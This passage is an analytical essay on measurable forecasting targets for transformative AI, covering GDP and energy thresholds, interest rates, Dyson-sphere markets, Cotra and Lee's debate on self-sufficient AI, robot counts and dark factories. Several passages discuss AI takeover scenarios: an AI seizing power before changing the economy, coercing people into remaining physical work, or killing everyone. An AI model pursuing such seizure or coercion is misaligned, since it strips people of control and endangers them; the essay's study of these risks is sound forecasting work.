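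Christiano expects growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay, Christiano's reason is that AI will greatly shorten product development, so companies could deploy each generation of AI widely enough to affect growth in the months or years before a substantially better one appears. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. The evidence about deployment so far is mixed. Programmers adopted coding agents within months, but human review has stopped most of the extra code from becoming finished software.

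The essay's historical example is less convincing. Kokotajlo argued that by 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. A critic replied in the essay's comments that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year for several centuries. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied by about 4,000 between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, while standard estimates are closer to 50. Kokotajlo responded with figures for world output that made 1700 look less unusual, but he conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

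Kokotajlo also distinguishes the speed of AI progress from the speed of economic growth. In one scenario, AI improves over several years in public view, but its products take so long to spread that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. In another, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI outwits its opponents quickly but is too expensive to change the economy much, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. By Christiano's test, the first takeoff is fast and the second slow, though people living through them would probably say the opposite.

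Events in 2026 fit the part of the argument about delays. AI had already sped up research at Anthropic, by METR's estimate, while AI companies' revenue was still tiny compared with world output. AI can therefore change one important activity before it changes total output. This doesn't show that a point of no return is near, or that one would come before growth speeds up.

### Transformation at ordinary growth rates

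The economists in the 2026 survey, who mostly don't share Kokotajlo's worries, also described a transformed world with ordinary growth. In their rapid scenario, growth is 3.5%, but only 55% of American adults are in the labor force by 2050, compared with about 62% now. The richest tenth of households own 80% of the wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

AI could also have political effects that would not show up in output statistics. A government that used AI surveillance to make its rule permanent would meet one of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI, even if its economy stagnated. In the most extreme case, growth stays normal until a superintelligent AI kills everyone.

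Regulation could also weaken the link between AI's abilities and economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will keep AI from transforming sectors such as housing and medicine. These sectors make up a large part of spending, so growth could stay low even while very strong AI tools transformed less regulated work, including AI research. The post uses the example of computers replacing typists, which would have shown up in employment figures for typists but not in GDP.

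If AI could do nearly all work cheaply, growth would stay at 3% year after year only if something held it there, such as strict laws in every large economy, a shortage of materials or a shift in spending towards slow-growing goods. The longer growth stayed normal, the more likely it would be that AI was less capable than it seemed. World output at 130% of its previous peak would be very strong evidence that something transformative had happened, while failure to reach that level within a few years of AGI would be much weaker evidence against it.

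### Interest rates as a signal

Growth statistics describe past growth, but financial markets reflect what people expect. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay published in January 2023, used market evidence to argue that traders were not expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years, whether or not the AI shared human goals. "EMH" stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what traders know.

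The argument relies on real interest rates, or interest rates adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Both expectations should push up long-term real rates, which were low in early 2023.

In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate is roughly people's impatience plus the growth they expect. If impatience is 1% and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were instead certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. No government bond has paid a real rate close to that, so savers are not certain of explosive growth.

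A small chance of it is much harder to detect. Suppose savers give a probability *p* that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in ten years' time. A 30-year bond is almost worthless to them in that future, because it pays out when everyone is already rich. They therefore value it almost entirely for the other futures, and the interest rate rises by about

−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30.

This is 2.3 percentage points if *p* = 50%, which would be noticeable, but only 0.35 points if *p* = 10%. The formula gives the same answers if *p* is the chance that AI will kill everyone before the bond pays out. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can all move rates by more than a third of a point, so low rates are good evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI is likely, but not against one that it has a 10% chance.

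Critics can also question whether traders would notice the signs of transformative AI in time. A trader who did could bet that interest rates will rise, but Sempere's objection to long-range forecasting prizes also applies to this bet, because winnings paid after transformative AI arrived might be worthless. The bet makes sense only if other traders change their minds well before then.

Another objection is that savers care about their own income rather than the average. In one economic model, AGI raises productivity by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Workers who feared this would save more now, which would push interest rates down. Rising rates would also be ambiguous evidence of growth, because heavy borrowing by AI companies to build data centres would raise rates whether or not the investment paid off.

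Interest rates reflect expected growth rather than expected AI capabilities. In the textbook model, rates would rise by only about one percentage point if traders were certain that rapid AI progress was coming and agreed with the surveyed economists about its effects.

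## Energy use and energy capture

Forecasters can measure the world's use of coal, oil, gas and electricity in joules, without prices, even when GDP misses the value of what people do with that energy. The usual measure is primary energy, which is energy in the form taken from nature, before power stations and refineries turn it into electricity or fuels.

### Barnett's three-part definition

In May 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, combined an energy target with two others. He dated transformative AI to the first year after 2022 in which any one of these happens:

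- Gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- World primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- Fewer than one billion "biological humans" remain alive on Earth.

The first part follows from Barnett's main argument, that AI will matter most by automating labor and that this will probably make the economy grow explosively. The second is there because energy use might still show the change if AI transformed the world quickly but official GDP figures were drastically wrong. The third covers AI that does terrible harm without an economic boom. Barnett had in mind the scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He thought this unlikely, but such an AI should still count as transformative even if it killed everyone before it raised output.

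None of the three parts mentions AI. A war or pandemic that killed more than seven billion people would meet the third part even if AI had nothing to do with it. So would a happy future in which most people had moved to other planets, or had copied their minds into computers and given up their bodies.

One reader objected that Barnett was really forecasting when somebody could afford the computing power to train such an AI. The reader argued that the first system might be expensive and good at only some things, so it could take years or decades to raise output or energy use by 30% in a year. Barnett replied that he had given his forecast a long tail to allow for such delays. He guessed that deployment would take one to three years after training and safety tests, even without regulation. Another reader thought the third part mattered most, because an AI that automated AI research could seize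 power before it had changed the economy much, which is close to Kokotajlo's argument about the point of no return.

Six months after Barnett published his definition, Aldred and Barnett opened their Metaculus question on transformative AI, which also has three parts. The thresholds may still differ, so anyone quoting the question's median as a forecast for the 2023 definition should first compare the two texts clause by clause.

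A target that can be met in any of three ways is at least as likely to be met by a given year as each of the three alone. If a forecaster thinks output has a 40% chance of passing its threshold by 2050 and energy has a 25% chance, their probability for the combined target must be at least 40%.

### The size of a 30% jump

World energy supply in 2025 was 600 exajoules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the energy in 40 million tonnes of hard coal. A 30% jump would add 180 exajoules, and there are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so the extra power is

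180 × 10¹⁸ J ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 5.7 × 10¹² W,

or 5.7 terawatts running day and night. China, the largest user, used 162 exajoules in 2025, so the world would have to add more than a second China in a single year.

At 2% growth a year, a 30% increase would take about 13 years (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 1.02). Growth was slower from 2015 to 2025, averaging 1.4% a year, and at that rate a 30% increase takes 19 years. Even solar power, which grew by 30% in 2025, added only about 2.3 exajoules of electricity, and the world would have to add nearly 80 times as much to increase its total energy use by 30%.

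The rule about the previous peak matters for energy as well as GDP. Energy supply fell in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. It rose by 5.1% in 2021, but only to 0.6% above the 2019 peak.

Energy use normally grows more slowly than output. The Energy Institute reports that energy demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years, while the world economy grew 14-fold. If that relationship held during an AI boom, 30% output growth in a year would raise energy use by only about 20%. Output would have to grow by 47% for energy use to grow by 30%. An economy full of chips and robots might need more energy than this relationship implies, but output would probably still pass its threshold first. This suits Barnett, who wanted energy as a backup in case the GDP figures failed.

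Few people have forecast the energy target separately. As of December 2024, 39 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every*. Their median was August 2082, with quartiles of December 2040 and March 2196. A smaller group of 19 forecasters expects much faster growth after AGI. Their median on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) was about 425,000, presumably in terawatt-hours, which would be two and a half times the 2025 level. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, consumption would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year for five years to reach that level, and growth could easily exceed 30% in one of those years.

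Both medians are hard to reconcile with expecting AGI around 2030, though different people may have answered the two questions. Metaculus has scheduled the second question to resolve on January 1, 2036, so unless that date moves, the question works only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031.

### Converting electricity into primary energy

Statisticians have to decide how many joules of primary energy a solar panel supplies. A coal-fired power station uses about three units of energy in coal to produce one unit of electricity and loses the rest as heat, but a solar panel burns no fuel that could be counted in the same way.

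*How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) describes two ways to count non-fossil electricity as primary energy. The substitution method counts the fossil fuel that would be needed to generate the same electricity. If fossil fuel plants are 40% efficient, 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity count as 250. The physical energy content method counts solar electricity directly, so 100 terawatt-hours count as 100. For nuclear power, this method counts the heat used to generate the electricity, so at an assumed efficiency of 33%, 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity count as about 300.

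The Energy Institute now uses the physical energy content method. This method assumes that geothermal power stations are 10% efficient, so each unit of their electricity counts as ten units of primary energy. The amount of new electricity needed for a 30% jump in primary energy use therefore depends heavily on its source. The world now generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

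| If all the new energy came from | Electricity needed for a 30% jump (terawatt-hours) | Share of current world generation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar or wind | 50,000 | 155% |
| Gas | 22,500 | 70% |
| Nuclear | 16,500 | 50% |
| Coal | 16,000 | 50% |
| Geothermal | 5,000 | 15% |

An AI industry that ran on solar power would thus need more than twice as much electricity as one that ran on gas to meet Barnett's threshold, even if the two did identical work. Under the substitution method, solar would need only about 22,000 terawatt-hours. These conversion factors set how much each kind of energy counts towards the total, as prices do for goods and services in GDP.

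The Energy Institute switched methods in 2025 and applied the change to every past year, so the new series has no artificial jump. By a rough calculation, the 2025 total is about 600 exajoules under the new method and would be about 650 under the old one. Comparing a new figure with a peak from an older edition would therefore show a false drop of about 8%, and a later return to the old method could create a similar false rise. An error of that size could not produce a 30% rise by itself, but it could change the result if the true rise were close to 30%.

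A change of method matters more when a question has a fixed threshold. Manifold's *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh?* relies on figures from Our World in Data, which used the substitution method when the market opened. A trader pointed out that cleaner energy would therefore do little to lower the total. Our World in Data has since changed its method, along with the Energy Institute. If energy use kept growing by 1.4% a year, it would pass 200,000 terawatt-hours around 2033 by the old method and around 2038 by the new one, so traders who bet on the early 2030s may lose money because of the change.

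It isn't clear whether the old series still exists, so the market's creator may be unable to use it to settle the market. The Energy Institute promises in its report to keep the series available online, but Ritchie and Rosado write that the institute no longer publishes it.

The Metaculus question *What will be global direct primary energy consumption (in terawatt-hours) in 2100?* is clearer, because "direct" normally means energy without the substitution adjustment. Its 15 forecasters had a median of 1.19 million terawatt-hours, about seven times the 2025 level. Steady growth of 2.7% a year would reach that level, so the forecast does not imply a 30% jump at any point this century.

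A forecast question also has to specify which statistical agency's data it uses. The International Energy Agency publishes its own series for total energy supply, described in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it excludes firewood people gather for themselves. It also adjusts growth rates for leap years. Dividing its 2025 total by its 2024 total gives growth of 1.4%, but the institute reports 1.7% because 2024 had an extra day. A question about growth should therefore specify whether it uses the published rate or the rate calculated from the totals.

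### Energy capture since the ice age

Energy capture is a broader measure for comparing societies over thousands of years. The historian Ian Morris defines it as all the energy that people obtain from food, fuel, animals, wind, water and other sources, and states it in kilocalories per person per day. His estimates for the most developed part of the West are about 4,000 near the end of the last ice age, 31,000 in the early Roman Empire, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000. Muehlhauser used energy capture as one of the six measures in his charts of human history.

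Energy capture per person grew sixfold between 1800 and 2000, which helps show what a transition "comparable" to the industrial revolution would involve. One year of 30% growth is far less than that, but seven such years in a row would match it. Barnett's energy threshold is therefore better understood as a sign that a transition is under way than as the transition itself.

Morris's measure has two drawbacks as a forecast target. It follows the leading region, which by 2000 was the United States, and most of the world uses far less energy. In 2025 the world average was about 48,000 kilocalories of traded energy per person per day. The measure is also per person, so if a catastrophe killed half the population and the machines kept running, energy capture per person would double. A forecast of AI's effects should use total energy capture instead.

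The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale based on total power in 1964, for classifying alien civilisations. In the version that most people now use, a Type I civilisation commands about 10¹⁶ watts, somewhat less than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A Type II civilisation commands roughly the output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later added a formula for the levels in between:

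K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

where *P* is power in watts. Humanity used 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025, which gives K = (13.28 − 6) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.73.

| Level | Power (watts) | K | Years to reach it at 1.4% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | | |
| After a 30% jump | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 0.74 | 19 | 1 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 450 | 24 |
| Type II | 10²⁶ | 2 | 2,100 | 112 |

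The scale is too coarse for most AI forecasts. An increase of 0.1 in K represents a tenfold increase in power, so the jump that would meet Barnett's criterion raises K by only 0.01. But the scale does show how quickly sustained explosive growth would push power use far beyond historical levels.

Such growth couldn't continue for long on Earth, where waste heat would become a problem well before a civilisation reached Type II. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, this would eventually push economic activity into space. "World" energy use might then leave out most of the energy machines captured, so a long-range question should specify whether energy captured off Earth counts.

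### AI able to build a Dyson sphere

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Building one around the Sun would make humanity, or its machines, a Type II civilisation, with about 20 trillion times as much power as the world uses now. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI *able* to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

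Nobody would deny that an AI able to enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere was transformative, whereas people dispute whether an AI that passes a set of exams is really general. A forecast for a finished sphere would have to be decades later than one for the ability to build it, because even if energy capture doubled every year, it would take about 44 years to reach the Sun's full output. The AI's owners might also choose not to build one.

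However, whether an AI is "able to" build a Dyson sphere depends on the resources it is assumed to have. An AI might be able to design one but have no factories. It might be able to build one if people gave it control of all the world's industry, or it might already control robots, mines and rockets that could do the job within a century. These abilities could arrive many years apart.

Traders raised this problem on Manifold's *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, a market inspired by Christiano's forecast. One asked whether a good plan for building the sphere would be enough. The creator answered that the AI must be able to wield enough productive capacity to build it. This makes the target depend on deployment as well as capability, because even a highly capable AI in a data centre would not qualify if it controlled no industry. Christiano's forecast might be quite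 different for that version.

Another trader said people could arguably build a Dyson sphere already, though it would take a very long time. The creator disagreed and said time would probably be a factor, but did not set a limit. When asked how anyone would test the ability, the creator invited suggestions and joked that they could ask the AI how to settle the market. The market's rules also let the creator decide by the spirit of the question.

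One trader suggested asking instead when an AI will "begin serious construction". Outsiders could observe construction, but "serious" would need a threshold, such as a given mass of collectors in orbit around the Sun. The forecast would also have to account for the delays that the "able to" wording excludes.

At one point traders gave an 8% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 49% by 2050. Their 2040 figure matches Christiano's, but their 2030 figure is only about half of his. They also gave 54% to "never, or later than 2050". That probability and the 49% for 2050 should total 100%, since exactly one of the two must happen, but they total 103%.

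### Transformation without an energy jump

AI could change the world enormously without using much energy. If each AI worker needed a kilowatt, including cooling, an AI for each of the world's roughly three billion workers would use three terawatts in total, or about 95 exajoules a year. Running them all on solar power would raise primary energy use by only 16%. Running them on gas would raise it by about 35%, because the power stations' waste heat would also count. Even with gas, energy use would grow too slowly to meet Barnett's threshold if companies took two or three years to install the AIs.

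Better efficiency could make energy use fall. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as waste heat, according to the think tank Ember in its foreword to the Energy Institute's report, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* (2026) similarly reports that about two-thirds of the energy in additional fossil fuel is lost as heat, while people can use nearly all the output of new wind and solar farms.

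People therefore get perhaps 200 exajoules of useful energy from the 600 exajoules of primary energy they now use. If AI helped them replace engines and boilers with electric machines that wasted almost nothing, 400 exajoules of primary energy could supply twice as much useful energy as today. Primary energy use would then have fallen by a third while living standards greatly improved. With so little waste, primary energy use would reach 130% of its 2025 level only if people used almost four times as much useful energy as they do now.

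Energy use is a limited check on mismeasured GDP. A boom in steel, robots and rockets that GDP missed would probably show up in energy data, but a cure for cancer, excellent free tutoring or an AI-run surveillance state would not. GDP might also miss the cure and the tutoring.

Energy use could also grow quickly without AI. Governments might pull carbon dioxide out of the air on a huge scale, or engineers might make fusion power very cheap. Either could raise energy use by much more than 30% over several decades. Neither is likely to add 5.7 terawatts in one year, because people would still have to build the power stations and the machines that use the energy. A real one-year jump of that size would therefore be strong evidence that something other than human labor was doing the building, though not seeing one would be only weak evidence that AI had changed little.

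### Data centres' share of electricity

AI's electricity use is a more sensitive measure than the world total because it would respond much earlier. The Metaculus question *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more of* asks when AI's share of world electricity use will reach a tenth. Its 94 forecasters gave probabilities of about 2% for 2027 or 2028, 12% for 2029 or 2030, and 86% for 2031 or later.

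Suppose AI uses 1% of the world's electricity and its use grows by 30% a year, a rate listed among the Metaculus question's key factors. If total electricity use grows by 3% a year, as it did in 2025, AI's share reaches 10% in about ten years. That would be a huge change for electricity companies, even though it would have little effect on world energy use. A tenth of today's electricity is about 3,200 terawatt-hours. Even if all of it were new demand, generating it would add about 2% to primary energy with solar or about 4% with gas.

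AI's share of electricity use is also hard to measure, because no meter separates AI from other computing. The data-centre figures in the Energy Institute's report are estimates, based on a database of sites and assumptions about how heavily they run. The figures include cooling, lighting and security, and cover all data centres, including those used for video streaming and bank records. They leave out AI that runs on phones or in cars. Anyone writing a question about "AI infrastructure" has to decide which of these to count, and whether to include chip factories.

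AI's share of electricity use can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If electric cars and heat pumps doubled the world's electricity use, AI would have to double its own use to keep the same share. A recession that closed steelworks could raise AI's share above 10% even if no new data centres were built. A threshold in terawatt-hours would avoid this problem, but as with any measure of electricity use, a wasteful AI would score higher than an efficient one that did the same work.

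## Industrial output and machine production without people

Electricity statistics measure how much power AI uses, but not how many people it takes to supply that power or build the machines that use it. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a forecast target that accounts for this human labor, "a completely self-sufficient AI population". She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

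### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Just to avoid shutting down, the AI would have to use robots to repair, and eventually replace, its power plants and the buildings that house its chips. Making more copies might at first take only better software, such as smaller models that fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, the AI would have to:

- mine very pure quartz and make silicon wafers from it
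- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using light
- construct new data centres and the power sources to run them.

The word "indefinitely" makes the target much harder to meet. The AI would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks that this would require new science and that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours.

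An AI could have all the necessary skills and still miss the target because people had kept some of the work. If people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots to save the grid, though Cotra says it might find a creative solution.

She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. Once AI can handle its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. The AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate. She wants the target to reveal important disagreements between her and anyone who expects a much longer delay.

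The target also suits Cotra's interest in whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But an AI could seize control before then and make people do the remaining physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, meaning that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably carry on for centuries. She gave these odds before METR's report on Anthropic. In November, she wrote that the report "naively" points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, but the report measured progress in AI models, not in mining or manufacturing.

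### Thresholds for AI production

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) applies her three thresholds to AI production as well as AI research. AI production covers chips, fabs (chip factories), the companies that equip the fabs, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. As with research, AI reaches adequacy when there would still be some output without people, parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when output would be higher without people than with them.

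Self-sufficiency doesn't coincide with any of these. Suppose that, with people's help, the AI industry adds new equipment equal to 30% of its stock each year, while 10% of the stock wears out. What happens after the people disappear depends on how much output falls:

| Fall in output without people | New equipment per year | Change in the stock per year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5% | Shrinks by 8.5% |
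| 67% | 10% | Stays the same |
| 50% | 15% | Grows by 5% |
| None | 30% | Grows by 20% |

The industry in the first row has reached adequacy, but half its equipment would be gone in about eight years. It might even have reached parity, if losing the AI would cut output by 96%. To be self-sufficient, this industry has to keep at least a third of its output. A slower-growing industry would have to keep more, because replacing worn-out equipment takes a larger share of its output.

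Production supremacy is a much higher bar. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that it would imply supremacy in practically any physical contest with an objectively measurable result, meaning that someone could explain the goal to an alien, who could then judge whether it had happened. Examples include launching something into space, mining ore and blowing something up. She reasons that making AI from raw materials takes an extremely wide range of physical and scientific skills, so if people only got in the way of that work, they would probably get in the way of building a dam or a rocket too. She expects that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that AI could easily take over the world if it tried.

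The argument is convincing for contests that consist of the same kinds of work. It is less convincing for a task such as heart surgery, which has a measurable result but isn't part of making chips. War also involves an opponent who adapts, although an AI with far better factories would start with a huge advantage.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) sets its milestone as parity in everything relevant to maintaining and improving the AI industry and to winning wars, with a median date of late 2034. It gives Cotra's median for AI production parity as mid-2032. Including war can explain only part of the gap, because the post's median for parity in AI research is also about a year later than hers. The post also defines parity slightly differently, by comparing losing the people with going back to the AI of 2020.

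### Lee's case for a longer wait

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficient AI to take far longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, he gave a median estimate of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

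Most of this disagreement is about robots. Lee had previously said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubted it would have enough robots to use them. This supports Cotra's case for including deployment in the target, since two forecasts of cognitive ability alone might have looked fairly similar.

Lee argues that today's humanoid robots are much worse than people at handling objects, partly because human hands have so many touch sensors. A prototype may also need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired humanoids after someone builds one with all the necessary abilities.

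Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The hardware already worked, and the company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread.

Cotra thinks robots' software limits them more than their hardware does. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and manufacturers would have a good reason to build more.

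The effect of frequent breakdowns depends on who does the repairs. If a robot works 140 hours a week and needs 14 hours of another robot's labor, repairs take up only a tenth of the robots' working time. If it needs a human mechanic or parts that only people can make, the AI isn't self-sufficient, even if the repair is quick.

Lunch delivery is also a poor guide to how fast companies will automate chipmaking, because it is much less profitable. Cotra points out that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and expects strong pressure to build more fabs. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he isn't sure that replacing routine labor would help much. The bottleneck may be tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but textbooks leave out. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks,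 the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable AI will be able to work out what is missing by trial and error. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the first argument is weaker for the thousands of less profitable suppliers that fabs depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work.

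Cotra also sees a route that needs few robots. Superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that very intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks it could take decades to develop. If Cotra is right about this route, AI could become self-sufficient with little sign of it beforehand in robot statistics.

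### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are. She therefore suggests weaker milestones based on how many people a given AI population would still need and whether those people would have to be experts. For example, a thousand unskilled people might wear cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do, while millions of robots did everything else.

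Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society this way, if people put up with it, at least a decade before robots could replace them affordably. But he thinks a thousand people would be far too few. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%, and the same is true of telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces worldwide. He first guessed that tens of millions would be needed, though he later said he didn't know the exact number.

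The number of people AI needs matters for AI risk because a few thousand people might be coerced or help willingly, which is much harder to imagine for millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production, record what people and robots do at each one, and track how the number of people needed shrinks.

A forecasting question about this number would have to fix the size of the AI population, since a few old data centres need far fewer people than an industry that doubles every year. It would also have to specify whether to count the people who support the workers. A million technicians need farmers, doctors and teachers, and if each technician needed one such person, the total would be two million. As with AI research, nobody will remove the people to check the answer, so forecasters need measures they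 can track instead.

### Industrial production indices

The US Federal Reserve publishes a monthly index of industrial production, which covers manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities. Such an index might rise unusually fast if industry could expand without waiting for workers.

But the index doesn't separate output that needed people from output that didn't. Wu Jiangmin and Hong Kerun (2026) report in *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting 'dark factories'"), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that AI-related industries such as chipmaking grew by more than 30% in the first half of 2026. New chip factories staffed by human technicians could produce the same growth. Automation can also distort the index. For some industries, the Federal Reserve estimates monthly output partly from the hours people work, so a factory that suddenly replaced its staff with robots might at first seem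 to be producing less.

### Robot counts

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes yearly figures for industrial robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in operation rose by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, and factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 11% more than the year before. The number in operation rose by about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 of the new robots replaced ones taken out of service.

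These figures can reflect one country's industrial policy more than progress in AI. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, up 20%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That increase of about 59,000 accounts for nearly all of the world's growth. The IFR's president credited China's ten-year-old national robotics strategy.

Broader robot counts are even easier to misread. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, but only about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids. A 10% rise in wheeled robot production would add 3.3 million robots, almost six times the number of arms made that year. The humanoid count is also a poor measure of work, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

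Cotra and Lee would interpret some robot counts differently. If specialised robots spread quickly but humanoids didn't, Cotra would still see progress towards self-sufficiency, as long as machines were taking over more of AI production. Lee would take the lack of humanoids as a sign that people were still essential, because a robot bolted to the floor usually needs someone to bring it parts and fix it.

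### Hours of labor per chip or megawatt

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes output and hours worked by industry, including chipmaking and electric power. Forecasters could combine the hours with counts of chips made or megawatts of capacity built. This combined measure would address Cotra's question more closely than a robot count does, because it measures human work directly.

Suppose the staff of a fab work 3 million hours a year and produce 30 million chips, which is six minutes of labor per chip. If the company moved a third of its staff to an outside repair firm, the figure would fall to four minutes, though the same people would be doing the same work. Making each chip half the size would also roughly halve the labor time per chip. And if the labor time per chip halved while output quadrupled, the fab would need twice as much human labor.

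Labor hours per megawatt depend heavily on what the forecast question includes. A solar farm needs most of its labor during construction, while a coal plant needs miners for as long as it runs. A megawatt of solar capacity also produces less electricity per year than a megawatt of nuclear capacity, so switching from nuclear to solar could lower the figure without making electricity production less dependent on people.

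Production can also depend on people even when the average labor time per unit is very low. If people spent an average of one second on each chip, but that time included repairs no robot could do, production would stop without them.

### Unattended factories

China has more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, 9,000 "advanced" ones, 500 "excellent" ones and 15 in the top tier, according to Wu and Hong. A smart factory can still employ plenty of people, so these counts don't show how much production runs without them. "Dark factories", which can run with the lights off, are closer to what Cotra has in mind.

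These factories still depend on people. Wu and Hong visited one in Shenyang, run by a machine-tool maker, where carts and robotic arms work through the night with hardly anyone in sight. Its AI safety system monitors for open flames and people smoking, so some people evidently still go in. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots handle everything from raw material to finished product, but staff control the process from a centre two kilometres away.

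A forecasting question could require a fab to run for 90 days with nobody on site and nobody operating it remotely. A visit from a repair crew would have to count as a failure. The question should also require normal output, since a fab could otherwise pass by running only its most reliable machines. The fab would also have to start with no more spare parts than usual, because a large enough stockpile could last 90 days while the fab still depended completely on the people who make the parts.

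## Physical limits on the speed of expansion

A chip factory that ran unattended for 90 days would show that machines can make chips without people, but not how soon the world could have thousands of such factories. Targets based on output or energy use depend on how quickly factories and other infrastructure can be built. Meeting Barnett's energy threshold, for example, would require building enough power stations and other equipment to supply 5.7 more terawatts in a single year. Forecasting when such a target will be met therefore requires an assumption, stated or not, about the pace of construction.

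### How fast capital can copy itself

Imagine an economy with one product, a general-purpose machine, and robots that do all the work. It starts with $100 of machines. In a year:

- the machines produce output worth $50, half their own value
- production uses up $20 of this (40%) as inputs
- another $5 replaces the 5% of machines that wear out
- the remaining $25 goes into new machines.

If *y* is yearly output per dollar of capital, *a* the share of output that production uses up and *d* the rate of wear, the growth rate is

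g = y(1 − a) − d = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 25% a year.

New machines start making more machines as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.8 years. Better AI shortens the doubling time only if it changes one of the three numbers. For example, running the machines day and night might double *y*, which would cut it to about 1.3 years. If people consumed half the surplus instead of reinvesting it all, the economy would take 5.5 years to double at the original *y*.

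Construction delays slow growth too. If new capital takes two years to start working, the doubling time rises from 2.8 years to 4.2. Delays also limit the benefit of better machines. With the two-year delay, quadrupling *y* would cut the doubling time only to 19 months, compared with seven months without it.

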